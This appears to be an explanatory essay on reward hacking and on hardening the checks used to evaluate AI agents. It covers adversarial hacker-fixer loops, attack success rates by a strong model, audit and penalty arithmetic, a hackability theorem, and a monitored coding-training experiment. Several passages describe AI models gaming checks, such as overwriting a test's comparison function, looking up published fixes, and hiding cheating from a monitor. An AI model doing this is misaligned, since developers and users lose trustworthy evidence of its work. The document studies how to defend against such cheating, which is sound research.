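Developers can also use AI models to find and close loopholes in a check. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with three roles. A hacker tries to pass the check without doing the task, a fixer changes the check to block the successful attack, and a solver does the task honestly to confirm that good work still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the limit of ten rounds is reached.

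The solver prevents repairs that are too strict. To save money on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a stored reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the attacks, and this went undetected because the reference solution didn't load code that way.

The loop reduced the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal-Bench, which gives agents varied tasks at a computer's command line. All the tested KernelBench tasks share one check, so a repair made for one task protects the others, while most Terminal-Bench tasks need their own repairs.

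Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first move the check into a separate environment and copy in only the files the agent is supposed to produce. The hacker can then read the check's code but not change it. A repair takes effect only if a reviewing model finds that it preserves the task, if every stored honest solution still passes, and if a new solver succeeds without hints.

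A relatively weak OpenAI model ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table gives the pass rate for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original check | After separation | After up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without help | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
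| Attacks after reading the check's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Honest attempts | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Quoting only the fall from 69.9% to 12.1% assumes that the decider will never learn how the check works. An attacker who has read the code still succeeds almost two times in three. A model that trains against the check for thousands of steps never sees the code, but it may learn much of what it would have learned by reading it.

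Repeated attacks found faults that a single round missed. In a task based on the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker replaced the number-comparison function with one that did nothing. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, the hacker found a way to overwrite that too, and the fixer then moved the comparisons into the test itself. Claude Opus 5 later failed in all three of its informed attacks on the task after these repairs, but succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance.

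The success rate of informed attacks fell mostly at the start, from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds and by another 13.7 points in the next thirteen. The safeguards for honest work let more attacks through. Without them, the success rate fell further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. Zeng and colleagues have not tested whether a hardened check holds up while a model trains against it.

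The loop can be inexpensive for simple tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite one that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Results are hard to compare between studies. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both report 3,632 successful attacks from what appears to be the same audit, but in a version of Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks, Zhong and colleagues count 13 as exploitable and Zeng and colleagues count 47. They may have used different methods to handle tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

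Which of two benchmarks rates as harder to attack can depend on whether the attacker has read the code. After hardening, Claude Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded 0% of the time on KernelBench and 12.1% on Terminal-Bench. When it had read the code, its attacks succeeded 81.1% of the time on KernelBench and 63.1% on Terminal-Bench.

### How often to audit

A delegator who cannot examine every pass can examine some at random and penalize any wrong ones. Suppose a wrong pass gains the decider g more than honest work would, an auditor examines each pass with probability q and always recognizes a wrong one, and the decider then loses L. The average gain from cheating is (1 − q)g − qL, so cheating does not pay when

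qL > (1 − q)g.

If the auditor examines 10% of passes, L must exceed 9g, and if the auditor examines 1%, L must exceed 99g. An auditor who examines 10% of passes but recognizes only half of the wrong ones examined catches 5% of all wrong passes, so L must exceed 19g.

The delegator can also reduce g by giving some credit for a correct report that a task is impossible, because the decider gains the most from cheating on tasks it cannot do honestly.

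The calculation assumes that the decider cannot predict the audits, knows q and L, and cares about its average result. It also assumes that the delegator can impose the penalty. A contractor can lose a contract, but an AI model in use has nothing obvious to lose, so in practice the penalty is a low score during training.

A model in training may not respond to that score as a calculating agent would. In the arithmetic and access-policy experiments, calculating the advantage involves dividing by the spread of the scores. A large penalty increases that spread, which cancels much of the penalty's effect.

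Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. Two cheat and would each score 1 if not examined, and two are honest but fail and score 0. The auditor examines each attempt with 10% probability and scores any cheating attempt it examines −9. L is then exactly 9g, so an agent maximizing its expected score would be indifferent between cheating and failing honestly.

| Audit result | Probability | Combined advantage of the two cheating attempts |
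|---|---|---|
| Neither caught | 81% | +2.00 |
| One caught | 18% | −0.98 |
| Both caught | 1% | −2.00 |

The average is about +1.42, so training would still make cheating more common. Raising the penalty L hardly helps. Even with an enormous L, the average is about +1.39, and the auditor would have to examine roughly 37% of attempts to make the average negative. If all four attempts cheat, their advantages always add up to zero, so audits don't make cheating less common overall. The arithmetic experiments are consistent with this, since using a perfect grader on every tenth step only slowed the worst collapse.

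The size of L matters more for training methods that do not divide by the spread. But rare, very large penalties would make training erratic, and a penalty that depends on getting caught may train a model to cheat in ways the auditor doesn't recognize.

### Whether a fixed check can last

Some researchers argue that every fixed check will eventually fail as deciders become more capable. The best-known mathematical result in this area comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They study *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions and may involve chance. Let J(π) be the average true value of a policy π and S(π) its average score on the check. The check is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

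S(π′) > S(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but makes the result worse.

In the paper's example, an owner wants a robot to clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values the rooms equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed list of rooms, because no list scores higher than one that is worth more to the owner.

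That second reward becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability one half, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It assumes that the true standard distinguishes between at least some of the available policies, and that these policies include an *open set*, meaning roughly a policy together with every small adjustment of it. An unhackable check must then either give all policies the same score or rank them exactly as the true standard does. This is because both averages are weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless the two sums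 give the same ranking, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well doesn't help, because that set also contains small adjustments in every direction.

The theorem doesn't estimate how much harm results from hacking a check or how likely training is to find a way to hack it. A tiny reversal between two policies that nobody would use is enough to make a check hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

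In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen models argues from its experience with training that no fixed reward can remain effective as the model improves. The team wants checks that are cheap enough for training, faithful to what the user intended and robust to optimization, but finds that most existing checks have only two of these qualities. For example, software tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user intended, while expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive.

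In its main experiment on cheating, the Qwen team trained a model to fix software, both with and without a *behaviour monitor*. The monitor examined the whole record of each attempt and penalized suspicious actions, such as looking up the published fix. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer read recent attempts and added new tricks to the monitor's list. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed with suspicious behaviour averaged 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without suspicious behaviour averaged 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it.

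Adding the two shares gives a pass rate of about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so someone who saw only the test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor both penalized cheating and measured it, and any cheating the model had learned to hide from it would have gone uncounted. The experiment also compares an updated monitor only with no monitor, so it doesn't show how well a monitor with a fixed list would have done.

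Another of the team's experiments suggests that a better fixed check can help a lot. When a judge graded websites from their code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code. A model trained with a judge that clicked through the site in a browser did not learn to do this, and it got better test scores.

There are three main replies to the claim that fixed checks must fail.

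A delegator can restrict the decider to a short list of approved plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, such as this list, there is an unhackable check that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true standard. But the proof shows only that such a check exists, and someone who doesn't know what the plans are worth cannot tell whether a particular check qualifies. A short list also excludes good plans that nobody listed.

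A sound check, such as a proof checker with a correct formal statement, limits wrong passes however capable the decider becomes. It can still be hackable in the theorem's sense because it may reject correct answers, though this does not let false claims pass. For example, a decider that proves half its claims in the required form scores higher than one that is always right but never writes a formal proof. The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's halting result to other questions about what programs do, but a check can stay sound by rejecting whatever it cannot settle.

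Finally, the check can improve along with the decider, as the Qwen team recommends. On Terminal-Bench, a weaker model built defences that worked fairly well against stronger ones, which is encouraging. But a person or model still has to recognize each new trick as cheating, and in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a language model did this. If an attack fools the judge, the loop will neither fix the weakness it exploits nor count the attack.

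### Two decisions, rated both ways

Suppose a housing association is considering two kinds of decision to delegate to an AI system. All the figures here are invented.

The first decision is whether to pay suppliers' invoices. Software compares each approved invoice with the order and the delivery record, which takes seconds. The AI system also files the delivery records, using emails from suppliers. A wrong decision means paying for goods that never arrived.

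The other is whether to replace tenants' boilers. An engineer spends an hour inspecting each boiler before removing it, without seeing the AI system's reasons. A wrong decision means replacing a boiler that a cheap repair would have fixed, and engineers sometimes miss this.

The association tests both checks on honest decisions, then has a strong model try to get wrong decisions approved, with five tries at each.

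| | Invoices | Boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | seconds | one hour |
| Honest wrong decisions that pass | 1% | 8% |
| Right decisions that fail | 1% | 3% |
| Cases where the attacker gets a wrong pass | 70% | 12% |
| Can the decider alter what the check reads? | yes | no |
| Measure again when | the AI system or the filing process changes | the AI system changes or engineers start to see its reasons |

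An ordinary checkability rating uses the first three rows and rates invoices as much more checkable than boilers. The attacker's results reverse that order. If each kind of work includes 100 cases that the AI system cannot get right, the check approves 1 wrong invoice decision and 8 wrong boiler decisions from an honest system, but 70 and 12 from a system that always games the check.

The AI system may fall somewhere in between. If it games a share c of the cases it can't get right, the expected number of wrong passes is 1 + 69c for invoices and 8 + 4c for boilers. These are equal when c is about 11%. If a wrong pass does equal harm in both kinds of work, and the cost of checking is ignored, the association should delegate invoices first only if it expects c to be below that level. A low measured rate of cheating could justify that choice, but only while the measurement remains valid.

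The association could also repair the check. Suppose warehouse staff enter the delivery records, the AI system can no longer change them, and the same attacker succeeds in only 5% of cases. The expected number of wrong invoices falls to 1 + 4c, which is lower than the figure for boilers however often the system tries to cheat. Invoices should then come first, provided the system is no better at cheating than the attacker was.
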